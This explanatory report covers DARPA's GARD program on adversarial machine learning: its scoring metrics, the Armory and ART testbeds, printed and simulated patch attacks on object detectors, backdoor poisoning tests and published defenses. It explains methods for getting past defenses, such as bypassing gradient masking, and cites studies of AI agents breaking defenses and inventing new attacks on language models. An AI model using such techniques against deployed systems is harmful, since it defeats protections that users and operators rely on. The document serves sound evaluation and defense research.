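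None of these had a numerical target, although DARPA wanted fewer misses in Phase 2 and better resistance to targeted attacks in Phase 3. But a defense might beat its DFOM target and still need too much computing to be usable, and DARPA said it would consider this when judging success or failure. The priorities could also differ between scenarios, with one penalizing slow defenses and another penalizing misses. The table of targets was therefore more a guide for discussion than a pass mark.

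Neither main score includes the defended model's accuracy without an attack. This is a large omission because many defenses lower that accuracy. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) avoids this problem by measuring the probability that a defended system classifies any scene correctly, given how likely an attack is.

Suppose the defense from the first example, which raises accuracy under attack from 10% to 50%, also lowers ordinary accuracy from 90% to 80%. Overall accuracy then improves only if more than one input in five is an attack. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the defense lowers overall accuracy by about 10 points. These figures treat all errors as equally bad. If an error under attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the defense is worth using once about one input in 400 is an attack. The testbed recorded ordinary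 accuracy for defended models, but a team could meet both targets with a system that no one would want to use.

### Averages, worst cases and proofs

DFOM and DIBD measure average performance against a particular attack, but a determined enemy would try several attacks and use whichever works on each image. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 images out of 100, and another fools it on a different 40. The model's accuracy is 60% against either attack alone but only 20% against an enemy who can use both, because it classifies just 20 images correctly under both attacks. Athalye and colleagues had recommended in 2018 that an image count as correct only if none of the attacks fools the model on it.

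This way of counting is now routine. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds. Different attacks usually succeed on many of the same images, so combining them lowers a defense's score less than in the example. For one defended model in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), accuracy under single attacks ranged from 60.4% under the weakest to 51.1% under the strongest. The image-by-image worst case was 49.7%, so most of the drop from 60.4% came from using a stronger attack rather than from combining attacks.

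A stronger test can also change which defense looks better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The first scores higher under an ordinary 100-step gradient attack, 48.4% to 46.0%, but the second scores higher under AutoAttack, 43.1% to 42.4%.

Even a worst case over many attacks is only a ceiling on a model's true robustness, since a better attack may come along. A certified guarantee is a floor. It is a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. A widely used method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The larger the majority, the larger the change that provably cannot overturn it. (Because the method estimates the majority from a sample of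 copies, the proof holds with a stated high probability.)

The guaranteed minimum accuracy tends to be low. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for an earlier smoothing method on CIFAR10, with a limit on the sum of all changes to an image. Certified accuracy is 69.8% for a total change of 0.5 and 29.2% for a total of 3.0. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 color values between 0 and 1, so a total of 3.0 lets the attacker push three values from one extreme to the other or shift all of them by about 0.001. By comparison, a sticker covering a quarter of the image can change 768 values by any amount within that range.

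Actual attacks usually do less damage than the proof allows for. In tests on detecting network intrusions, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found robustness to transfer attacks up to 30 points above the certified figure, although the two figures count slightly different sets of inputs. True worst-case robustness lies between the certified figure and the one measured under attack, and the gap is often wide. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available, but pointed out that each proof covers only the specific examples checked and gives no assurance about new images.

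### What "guaranteeing" could mean

The word "Guaranteeing" in the program's name has at least three possible meanings. The strictest is a proof, in the form of the conditional bounds that DARPA wanted from GARD's theory teams. But a team could meet every target in the table without proving anything, and a proof earned no extra credit in either score.

A looser, statistical meaning is that on nine samples out of ten, the defense recovers a stated share of the accuracy lost to a stated attack. Meeting the targets would have established this, on the strict reading of the percentile rule. It is useful to know, but engineers would normally call it a test result.

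The loosest meaning is the goal that program manager Bruce Draper gave in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, which was to develop tools "so that all systems are safe". No score in the program could have shown that all systems were safe. With N at 90% and P at 10%, a defense that just reaches the final image target of 0.95 gets 86% of images right under attack and 14% wrong.

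## Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and training for evaluators

The contractor Two Six Technologies built Armory, the testbed that produced the accuracy figures used in GARD's scores. Armory takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that IBM started before GARD. DARPA's public release of December 2021 included both tools, MITRE's APRICOT dataset of photographs of adversarial patches, and a Google Research course for people who test defenses.

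### One evaluation, step by step

An Armory evaluation starts with a configuration file, a short text file that lists the parts of the test. The overhead-image test from the previous section works like this:

1. The user writes or copies a configuration file. It names the dataset, the model, the attack and its settings, the defense, and the container in which the test will run. One command then starts the test.
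2. Armory launches the container, a sealed package of software with a fixed version of every library. The same file should therefore give much the same result on a laptop and on a rented cloud machine.
3. Armory loads the dataset. This one has 700 images for each of 45 kinds of place, with 100 of each set aside for testing.
4. Armory loads the model, a standard image network that its developers trained first on ImageNet's photographs and then on overhead images.
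5. If the file names a defense, Armory attaches it to the model. Here it is JPEG compression, applied to each image before it reaches the network.
6. The model classifies the unaltered test images. The attack then alters them, and the model classifies them again.
7. Armory saves the scores to a folder outside the container and removes the container.

A run with no defense gives N, the accuracy without an attack, and P, the accuracy under attack. A run with JPEG compression gives B, and a run with a team's own defense gives M.

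Armory's B of 40% for this test came from an attack that targeted the undefended model and ignored the compression, so the true figure is probably lower. A team whose defense faced an adaptive attack would have been compared with a baseline that faced an easier one.

Poisoning tests take longer because the attack happens during training. The simplest backdoor test uses photographs of German traffic signs. Armory adds a trigger to some training images, changes their labels to the attacker's chosen class, and trains a model on the result. It then measures the model's accuracy on clean test images, both overall and for the class under attack. Finally, it adds the trigger to test images of that class and measures the overall accuracy and how often the attack succeeds.

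Armory also includes two artificial defenses for comparison. The "perfect filter" removes exactly the poisoned images from the training data, and the "random filter" removes images at random. A useful filter should score somewhere between them.

### Why the parts are interchangeable

Two Six wrote every attack and defense in Armory as a subclass of one in ART, meaning code that accepts the same commands as its parent. For example, every ART attack on a finished model has a command that takes in images and returns altered ones. Armory can therefore combine attacks and defenses for the same task without new code for each pair, so 20 pieces of code are enough to test ten attacks against ten defenses in all 100 combinations.

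This also makes results easier to compare. If two teams each write their own version of an attack, one defense may look better only because its team wrote a weaker attack.

A drawback of shared platforms is that one mistake affects everyone's results. DeepSec, an earlier platform for comparing defenses, had this problem. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), some of DeepSec's code was wrong, and it tested defenses with adversarial examples made for undefended models.

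### What ART was, and what GARD paid for

IBM started ART in 2018 as free software. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a library that worked with nine machine-learning frameworks and let users combine several defenses on one model. In July 2020, IBM moved the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, but IBM's team continued to lead development.

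Version 1.4 followed later that year. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, it covered four threats: altered inputs, poisoned training data, theft of a model through repeated queries, and attacks that reveal private facts about the training data. By then ART had more than 40 contributors.

DARPA paid IBM to maintain and extend the library, IBM manager Nathalie Baracaldo Angel told VentureBeat. Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD took IBM's existing library and "made it better". Baracaldo Angel listed object detection, object tracking and audio among the additions since 2018. These were all GARD tasks, so the program probably paid for much of that work. It is less likely to have paid for the privacy attacks, which GARD's solicitation excluded and which IBM promoted to companies worried about data-protection rules.

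### ART and Armory after the funding ended

DARPA planned to step back once the tools could be maintained without its support. In a 2023 interview for the Open Source Initiative podcast episode *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said he hoped an "active international open-source community" would continue the work after 2024. He expected IBM to lead the work on ART and Two Six to lead the work on Armory. ART was meant for developers building defended systems, and Armory for the separate teams that test systems before an organization buys or deploys them.

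ART did much better than Armory:

| Tool | Last recorded change | Stars on GitHub | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | December 2025 | 6,028 | 27,716 |
| Armory, original version | before mid-2024 | 183 | 227 |
| Armory-library, its successor | about July 2025 | 18 | 61 |

The June 2026 figures for ART come from OpenTrain, which tracks research code, and pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, which counts downloads. The somewhat older figures for the other two come from a directory of scientific software, in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* and *armory-library*. Download counts include repeated installs by automated systems and miss private copies, including the Pentagon's own version of ART. But these flaws can't explain a gap of more than 400 to 1 between ART and Armory-library. The community of testers that Draper hoped for does not seem to have formed around Armory.

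ART has slowed down too. It has had 67 releases, an average of about one every five weeks, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, but in June 2026 the newest was still version 1.20.1, from July 7, 2025. That version also has a security flaw. Model files can contain hidden programs, and one component of ART loads these files without the setting that blocks such programs, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*. An attacker who plants a malicious file where that component will load it can take control of the computer running the test.

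Such decline is normal for the field. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 such tools and counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the previous 180 days. Only five were active on January 21, 2026. The researchers estimated that half of all tools become inactive within about 3.4 years. ART's December 2025 change was recent enough for it to qualify as active in January, but without another change it would no longer have qualified by mid-June.

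Two Six began Armory-library in 2023, with money from DARPA and from an Army contract for JATIC, a Pentagon effort to build AI testing tools. The company told users outside GARD to use the new library and reserved the original Armory for GARD's own teams. The library doesn't need containers. It runs a model on normal data, then on attacked data, then with a defense added, and reports scores for each stage. It covers only attacks on trained models, with poisoning "planned for future releases".

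Armory-library, Armory's successor, requires exactly version 1.15.1 of ART, so its users do not get anything ART has added since, such as the two attacks and the detector introduced in *ART 1.19.0*. Fixing the version keeps old results repeatable, but it is a poor fit for a tool meant to test defenses against the latest attacks. Armory-library has no recorded changes since about July 2025, so it looks unmaintained, although Ecosyste.ms still reproduces a notice in which Two Six describes it as under active development.

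### Practicing on broken defenses

Google Research's contribution to GARD, the Self-Study repository, was meant to help people learn to find the weak points of unfamiliar defenses, a skill that software can't teach. Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin published it in 2020 as a course of exercises. It contains defenses for the reader to break, each based on a common idea from the literature and simplified to make it easy to analyze. DARPA called these defenses "test dummies" and said they were known to be broken.

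A typical flaw is gradient masking, in which the defense hides the gradient but leaves the weakness in place. Defensive distillation failed for the same reason. The 1,000-pixel picture of a tank, scored with weights of +0.1 and −0.1, illustrates the problem. Without a defense, changing every pixel by 0.01 lowered the picture's score from +0.5 to −0.5.

Suppose a developer adds a defense that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier adds up the score. A gradient attack begins by computing how much a tiny change in each pixel changes the score. With rounding, a tiny change almost never affects the score, because 0.62 and 0.6201 both become 0.6. The gradient is zero, so the attack has no direction to move in and the answer remains "tank". If this happened on every image, the defense would get a perfect DFOM of 1.

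But rounding has not made the classifier safer. If brightness values are spread evenly, a change of 0.01 in the attacker's direction pushes about one pixel in ten across a rounding boundary to the next tenth. About 100 pixels therefore change by a full 0.1, and the other 900 don't change. Each of the 100 lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which adds up to 1.0. The score again falls to about −0.5, as it did without the defense.

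To find this attack, the attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, then tries the altered picture on the real, defended model. This works because a rounded picture is nearly the same as the original. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method against several defenses in 2018, and ART now does so by default for many defenses that alter the input. A search that tries changes without using gradients and keeps the ones that lower the score would also expose the problem.

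Hidden gradients remained common long after researchers knew about them. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) examined a defense that a leading security conference had accepted. The defense's evaluation code had a bug, and changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. In another essay, Carlini complained that recent papers argue at length that their defenses do more than break the attacker's search, when "in all cases, they are" doing only that.

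The exercises are easier than the real thing. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, used 24 of them to test whether AI agents could break defenses, alongside 51 implementations from real research code. The agents followed the steps that a human expert would take:

1. Get the defended model to run.
2. Rewrite it so that it has a gradient.
3. Take one step along the gradient to check that the direction is useful.
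4. Repeat the step many times.

The agent that did best on the exercises broke 18 of the 24, but only 13% of the real defenses. The agent that did best on real code got 31 of the 51 implementations running, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11. In the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. Current models are much stronger than these 2025 models, but the gap still suggests a limit of the course. It teaches people to recognize a flaw in clean code, but much of an evaluator's time goes into getting messy code to work at all.

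### Draper's case for publishing everything

Draper took over GARD shortly before the work began, after the previous manager had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. His comparison with cryptography is based on how cryptographers come to trust a cipher. They publish it for anyone to attack, and if it survives years of attacks, they trust it more than a secret cipher that only its designers have tested.

Draper gave the Open Source Initiative several other reasons. An enemy could paralyze a city by making self-driving cars crash, so protecting only military systems would not be enough. Software also crosses borders, and safe American software is of little use if it depends on unsafe software from abroad. He did not expect anyone to find a perfect defense, but if developers all used ART's standard commands, each new defense could reach them quickly. He wanted this system in place before large attacks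 began. He said malware writers had already fooled a company's AI-based malware detector in 2017 and then attacked its customers.

The comparison with cryptography has a weakness, which Draper partly acknowledged. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds, and he said that adversarial machine learning had no equivalent. Public testing has also left cryptography with a few designs that people have good reason to trust, whereas in adversarial machine learning it has eliminated most defenses and left little besides adversarial training, which has many limits of its own. Users can therefore usually replace a broken cipher, but they may have nothing better to switch to when a defense is broken.

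The main objection to open release is that a free library of attacks also helps attackers. The Linux Foundation lists 39 attack modules in ART, and anyone can run them without understanding the papers behind them. *Claudini* (2026) provides some direct evidence that such a library is useful for attack. AI agents with access to more than 30 existing attacks on language models invented new ones that beat them all, while agents without the library did significantly worse.

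The objection is reasonable but not very strong in GARD's case. The program's rules limited it to published attacks, so secrecy would have kept little from a capable enemy, who could read the same papers. It would have been hardest on developers without a research team, who most need a ready-made test. Ordinary computer security has long accepted similar tools, such as Metasploit, a widely used free tool that comes with ready-made attacks on many common weaknesses. The argument for openness would be much weaker for new attacks on systems already in use.

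Draper's interview also confirms that the program had a narrow aim. When the hosts asked whether GARD studied the dangers of AI itself, he answered that it studied how an adversary could make a system fail. He said that where to use systems that "behave as advertised" was a separate question for policymakers.

### What a standard test can establish

A standard test is good at rejecting defenses. If an existing attack breaks a defense within the agreed limits, nobody needs to design a better attack. Standard software also saves much repair work. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defenses with public code but could get only 46 to run, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Armory's containers were a sensible answer to this problem.

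Passing a standard test shows much less. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Even an honest attempt at a custom test is often too weak, and a set of ready-made attacks is weaker still. ART can supply parts for a custom attack, such as a reliable gradient method, but the evaluator still has to work out how the defense affects the gradient and how to get around that effect.

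Custom attacks can also contain errors. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that the code for one such attack allowed changes up to 20 times larger than the agreed limit. When the attack stayed within the limit, the defense kept some of its robustness. A standard library can prevent this kind of mistake by automatically checking the size of every change, even in custom attacks.

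The same difficulty has carried over to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers still tested defenses with generic attacks, and that stronger, adaptive attacks got past those defenses. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that strong tests had become harder to automate because the best attacks on language models depended on human improvisation. *Claudini* weakens that argument, at least for white-box attacks, because its agents designed, ran and improved their attacks with no human involved. The agents relied heavily on a library of the kind GARD helped to build.

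## Test scenarios and what the defenses achieved

GARD's most realistic tests used object detectors, models that draw a box around each object in an image and label it. A patch can make a detector miss an object, mislabel it, or report an object that isn't there. The tests began with patches printed on card and later moved to a driving simulator, where evaluators could redesign the patch for each new defense.

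### Sixty patches and twenty photographers

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, built the APRICOT dataset to find out how well printed patches work outside the laboratory. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) paired ten target objects, such as a bottle, a cat and a person, with three common detectors. They made a round patch and a square patch for each pairing, 60 in all. Each patch was meant to make the detector report the target object where there was only a piece of card. Such an error might make a self-driving car brake hard for no reason an observer could see.

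A pattern computed for one image tends to fail in print, because the camera captures it at a different size and angle. MITRE's team addressed this with a method called Expectation over Transformation. At each step, a program pastes the pattern into ordinary photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, then adjusts it to raise the detector's average confidence in the false object. The team ran 500 steps for each pattern and printed the results ten inches wide.

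Twenty volunteers took three patches each and photographed them with their phones in at least five public places. By the end of the summer of 2019 they had 1,011 photographs, in which the patch generally fills about 2% of the picture. The team also pasted the patches into other images digitally, for comparison. The table gives the share of images in which a patch produced a false detection, averaged over all 60 patches:

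| Detector | Pasted in, target object | Photographed, target object | Photographed, any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 24% | 11% | 38% |
| SSD | 9% | 2% | 17% |
| RetinaNet | 27% | 4% | 31% |

White-box attacks mostly did better. Patches designed for Faster R-CNN made it detect their target object in 50% of the digital images but only 17% of the photographs.

Most of the drop probably comes from the size of the patches rather than from real-world conditions protecting detectors. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image. Among patches that filled less than 10%, the success rate was 7% in digital images and 15% in photographs. The attack worked in all 11 photographs where the patch filled more than 10% of the picture. An attacker with a large poster would therefore succeed much more often than the averages suggest.

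The figures for "any object" probably overstate the danger. Round patches were often misidentified as kites, frisbees or doughnuts, and square ones as televisions or books. A detector might make the same mistakes with any brightly colored disk or square.

Patches bold enough to survive printing are also easy to detect. Braunegg and colleagues trained a separate detector on artificial images to locate patches, and it reached an average precision of 0.94 on APRICOT. A version trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, so both probably learned to find colorful, busy shapes rather than anything specific to attacks. The team expected that an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it, for instance by using more natural colors.

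### Green screens in a simulator

*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) objects that APRICOT cannot support adaptive attacks, because an attacker cannot redesign a patch that is already in a photograph. It adds that APRICOT's labels are incomplete and that more photographs would be slow to collect.

GARD's evaluators replaced the printed patch with a green screen. During a test, the attack program fills the green area with a pattern computed for that model and defense, and adjusts the pattern's colors to match the scene's lighting. The first dataset of this kind, Dynamic APRICOT, shows each of 15 scenes with three screen shapes from three distances, three heights and three angles, for a total of 1,215 images.

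Later datasets came from CARLA, a free driving simulator that renders streets, traffic, weather and sensor readings. One set shows streets from the level of a car or pedestrian, and another shows them from overhead. According to Armory's *Adversarial Datasets*, the patches covered at most 1% of the image in an early version of the street-level test set, and the attacker could use any colors within them.

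The simulation in GARD's seventh evaluation was less realistic than it could have been. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the evaluators pasted patches into finished images instead of having CARLA render them as part of the scene, so shadows and reflections on the patches were only approximate. In 2022, Liu, Singh and colleagues at Intel and MITRE had released a tool that made full rendering easier. It paints the pattern onto an object inside the simulator, so the pattern goes through the same lighting and camera effects as everything else.

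### What a patch did to the baseline detectors

The CARLA tests use mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. For each kind of object, the evaluator ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list, noting at each correct box what share of the boxes so far were correct. The average of these shares is the score for that kind of object. Missed objects and confident false alarms both lower it. The final score is the average over all kinds of object, which in the street-level tests were just vehicles and pedestrians.

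Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* lists these test results for the stronger of two attacks:

| Scene and sensor | Images | No attack | Patch, no defense | Patch, JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, color | 20 | 0.79 | 0.38 | no score |
| Street, color and depth | 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Overhead, color | 15 | 0.60 | 0.04 | no score |
| Overhead, color and depth | 15 | 0.58 | 0.19 | no score |

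GARD's main score, DFOM, is the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers. For the second row, it is (0.57 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or about 0.18, which is below even the Phase 1 target of 0.3. This calculation uses precision in place of accuracy, and the result is rough because the test used only 20 images. The defense, JPEG compression, was Armory's baseline, not an entry from one of GARD's teams.

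Armory has no defended scores for the color-only tests because its JPEG code did not provide a full gradient for the attack to follow. An attacker can get around this the same way as with the rounding defense in the previous section. Without a baseline score, nobody can calculate DIBD, GARD's other main score, for these tests.

The results also depend heavily on the attack. A weaker attack on the same street scenes and color detector lowered the score only from 0.79 to 0.72.

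Most of the damage at street level came from false detections, which rose from about 4 per image to about 43. The share of real objects that the detector missed also rose, from 16% to 40%. Mean average precision can understate this damage because false boxes hardly lower it if their confidence is low. In later Armory results, apparently for new overhead scenes, one attack produced 71 false objects per image, while mean average precision fell only from 0.74 to 0.60. A planning system that had to react to 71 extra vehicles and pedestrians might be affected more than that score suggests.

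The depth sensor helped more than compression. *Talk Proposal* (2019), an early plan for testing attacks in CARLA, had suggested that depth readings could protect a detector because an attacker would have to change an object's shape as well as its color. GARD's tests let the attacker alter depth readings too, by up to 3 meters at street level. Even so, detectors that used depth kept more of their precision than color-only detectors, most clearly in overhead views.

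JPEG compression sometimes made results worse. In the later results, a patch cut a color-and-depth detector's score from 0.78 to 0.20 without a defense and to 0.05 with compression, a DFOM of −0.26. The strongest attack on a color-only detector cut its score from 0.74 to 0.00 on one set of 25 images and to 0.01 on another.

Video models did no better. In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, a model follows one pedestrian through a video and is scored on how much its box overlaps with the true one. A patch reduced the average overlap from 0.52 to 0.15, and video compression raised it only to 0.17. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* covers the harder task of following several pedestrians at once. There, a patch cut the detection score from 0.49 to 0.18, but the score for recognizing the same person from frame to frame fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, so a better detector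 would fix most of the problem.

### Finding the patch and covering it

The most fully documented defense from a GARD team is *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland. It starts from the observation that a patch can disrupt detections far from it, because detectors use the whole scene as context. The defense finds the patch, paints over it in black, and passes the image to an ordinary detector, which needs no retraining.

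A small neural network, the segmenter, marks each pixel that seems to belong to a patch. The team first trained it on 55,000 images with patches made to attack the detector, then generated patches designed to evade the segmenter itself and trained it on those too.

An attacker can still cause the segmenter to miss part of a patch, so a second step fills in the shape. Suppose the patch is a square with sides of s pixels. The program considers every square Q of that size in the image and compares it with the segmenter's rough mask R. It keeps Q if

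$$\frac{d(R,Q)}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

where d(R, Q) is the number of pixels on which the two disagree and γ is a chosen tolerance. It then blacks out every pixel that lies in any of the squares it has kept.

With a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and a tolerance of 0.2, for example, the program keeps every square that disagrees with the rough mask on at most 2,000 pixels. If the segmenter makes no more than 2,000 mistakes, the true patch is one of those squares, and the program is guaranteed to cover all of it. The guarantee does not hold if the attack makes the segmenter miss the patch altogether. When the patch size is unknown, the program tries several sizes.

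The team tested the defense on 1,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels at a random place in each. The scores are mean average precision:

| Defense | No attack | Attack on the detector only | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Adversarial training | 0.402 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| JPEG compression | 0.456 | 0.372 | 0.180 |
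| Segment and Complete | 0.490 | 0.450 | 0.440 |

JPEG compression works fairly well until the attacker takes it into account, and then it loses nearly all of its benefit. Segment and Complete loses almost none of its benefit against such an attacker, and it doesn't lower precision on clean images. Most of its protection comes from the second round of training. Under adaptive attack, the segmenter scored 0.187 with only the first round, 0.405 with both, and 0.440 with shape completion added.

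The evidence from printed patches is more limited. On 138 APRICOT photographs, the defense cut the number in which a patch caused a detection of its target object from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). The team had trained the segmenter on APRICOT's other 873 photographs, so the segmenter had already learned from patches that MITRE made in the same way.

Later tests by other researchers were less favorable. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defenses and found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed Segment and Complete. The defense also did badly on unfamiliar patterns, with an average precision for detecting people of only 0.04 against one type of patch missing from its training data. After Zheng and colleagues retrained the segmenter on a wider range of patches, still without that type, the score rose to 0.71. Finding and covering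 patches therefore seems a sound approach, but the original training data was too narrow.

More varied data solves only part of the problem. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes CARLA tests of a version of the defense retrained on patches from that simulator. This version removed noisy-looking patches perfectly but missed a mosaic camouflage that resembled the surroundings. Its shape-completion step also covered too much of the scene, which made real objects harder for the detector to find.

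### Defenses that rely on a consistent scene

Intel and Georgia Tech planned to use consistency across space, time and meaning to protect object detectors. They have released the source code and trained weights of their GARD submissions, but the repository's introduction contains no scores or explanation of the methods, so the work is hard to judge without running it.

Two experiments by Liu, Singh and colleagues show how defenses of this kind can fail, though it is unclear whether either defense was a GARD entry. One defense, for video from a fixed camera, erased the unchanging background, so a patch on a wall disappeared while a person walking past remained visible. When the researchers made the camera move slightly, the background was no longer constant and the patch stayed in the picture. An attacker could presumably get the same result by wearing the patch.

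The other defense looked for regions with unusual colors, fine texture or strong saturation. It found the patch in low-resolution images, the kind its developers had trained it on. On a high-resolution image, it marked the wrong location for the patch and flagged ordinary parts of the scene.

A fixed photographic dataset would not have revealed either weakness, because the camera never moves and the resolution never changes. In CARLA, the researchers could change one setting and run the test again. This also helps attackers, since a patch computed from a single tracking video worked poorly on new videos, but one computed from ten varied videos worked on people approaching from any direction.

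### Poisoned data and sound

GARD's poisoning tests went beyond the simple backdoor test on traffic signs, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images. In a "clean-label" attack, the labels stay correct, so a person checking the data would notice nothing odd. Another attack, Witches' Brew, uses no trigger and makes the model misclassify a few test images chosen in advance. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning* applies poisoning to object detectors, with triggers placed inside the boxes around objects.

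Most of Armory's baseline defenses try to find the poisoned images and remove them. DP-InstaHide, from Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland, instead weakens the influence of every image by blending several training images into one and adding random noise. If one of four blended images contains a trigger, the trigger keeps only a quarter of its original contrast, and the noise may mask it.

This method comes with a proof based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one item of data can affect a result. Changing one training image can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, and changing k images can multiply it by at most e^(kε). A smaller ε means more noise. Because the limit applies to every possible change, it also covers adaptive attacks.

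The limit is only useful when there are few poisoned images. With an ε of 0.1, it allows one image to raise the probability of a backdoor by about 11%, but it allows a hundred images to raise it by a factor of about 22,000, which is no protection. An attacker who controls 1% of a set of 50,000 images can poison 500 of them. The proof doesn't help at that scale, so any protection depends on how the method performs in practice.

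GARD's audio tests covered speaker identification and speech recognition. In one speech test, the attacker tries to reverse the meaning of a sentence while changing as few words as possible, so that "do not open the gate" might become "do now open the gate". This is a sensible test because the usual measure, the share of words transcribed wrongly, would barely change. But the attacks were inserted directly into the audio file, and the most realistic version added only one simulated echo, with no loudspeaker, microphone or room. The baseline defense was MP3 compression, the audio equivalent of JPEG.

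### Whether GARD met its targets

No final technical report on whether GARD's teams met the phase targets appears to be public. The best evidence comes from papers the teams published during the program, the strongest of which is Segment and Complete.

Its DFOM under adaptive attack, calculated from the COCO results above, is (0.440 − 0.144) / (0.490 − 0.144), or 0.86. This beats the Phase 2 target of 0.7 but misses the final target of 0.95. Its DFOM was only 0.88 even against the attack that ignored the defense. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because a patch hides whatever is behind it. On overhead images with a patch of the same size, its DFOM under adaptive attack was 0.77.

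Segment and Complete's DIBD depends on how the evaluator treats the baseline. If both defenses face adaptive attacks, Segment and Complete gains 8.2 times as much precision as JPEG compression, above the final target of 3 for images. If both face the attack that ignores them, the ratio is 1.34, just enough to pass Phase 1.

The team ran these tests itself with an adaptive attack it had designed, and Zheng and colleagues later got past the defense. The true DFOM against a determined attacker is therefore lower than 0.86, perhaps much lower. GARD's teams may well have met the early image targets in some scenarios. Probably none of them recovered 95% of the lost precision against strong adaptive patches, because nothing published since clearly does so.

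### Object detectors in 2025 and 2026

Defenses have improved, but mainly against attacks designed without them in mind. Zheng and colleagues built a set of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch and tested nine practical defenses on 11 detectors. Without a defense, average precision for detecting people was 0.31. Segment and Complete raised it to 0.61, and the best defense, NutNet, to 0.77.

Adaptive attacks got past many of these defenses. PAD held up relatively well, and it relies on a large image-segmentation model that is difficult to attack through its gradients. But it takes about 32 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle. When the researchers photographed printed patches with a phone, PAD did worse than several simpler methods, because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

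Zheng and colleagues also tested two defenses with mathematical proofs. Against a single patch on one detector, these defenses scored about 0.69, while NutNet scored 0.87. But the proofs also cover adaptive patches within the stated limits on size and number, so the proven defenses may be more useful to someone who expects a capable enemy.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) found that modern attacks that alter the whole image transfer poorly to newer detectors built on transformers, the type of network behind language models. This gives some protection if the attacker has no access to the model, but transformers are not necessarily hard to attack. In the patch tests by Zheng and colleagues, where the attacker had full access, a transformer-based detector had the lowest undefended score of all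 11 detectors, at 0.05. Transfer attacks are also improving. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports patches that work across several detectors and datasets and do more damage than those from three earlier methods.

Winter and colleagues, with funding from the European Defence Fund, also compared adversarial training methods. Training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims, such as moving a box and changing its label, gave more robustness than training on any single attack. They complained that researchers still used different datasets, measures and limits on the attacker, which made their results almost impossible to compare. Zheng and colleagues had said much the same about patch defenses, so Armory has evidently not solved this problem.

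*ARMOR* (2026) reports one of the best recent results against printed patches. It describes a training method for detectors that work from aerial images, tested with patches on the roofs of real cars. A patch reduced an undefended detector's average confidence that a car was present from 0.83 to 0.01, while a detector trained with the new method kept a confidence of 0.75. With motion blur, the new detector's confidence was 0.59 under attack, but its confidence in cars without a patch was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended detector. The printed patches were transfer attacks, so the physical tests don't show how well the method would work against a printed patch designed to defeat it.

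## IARPA's TrojAI program and the search for hidden backdoors

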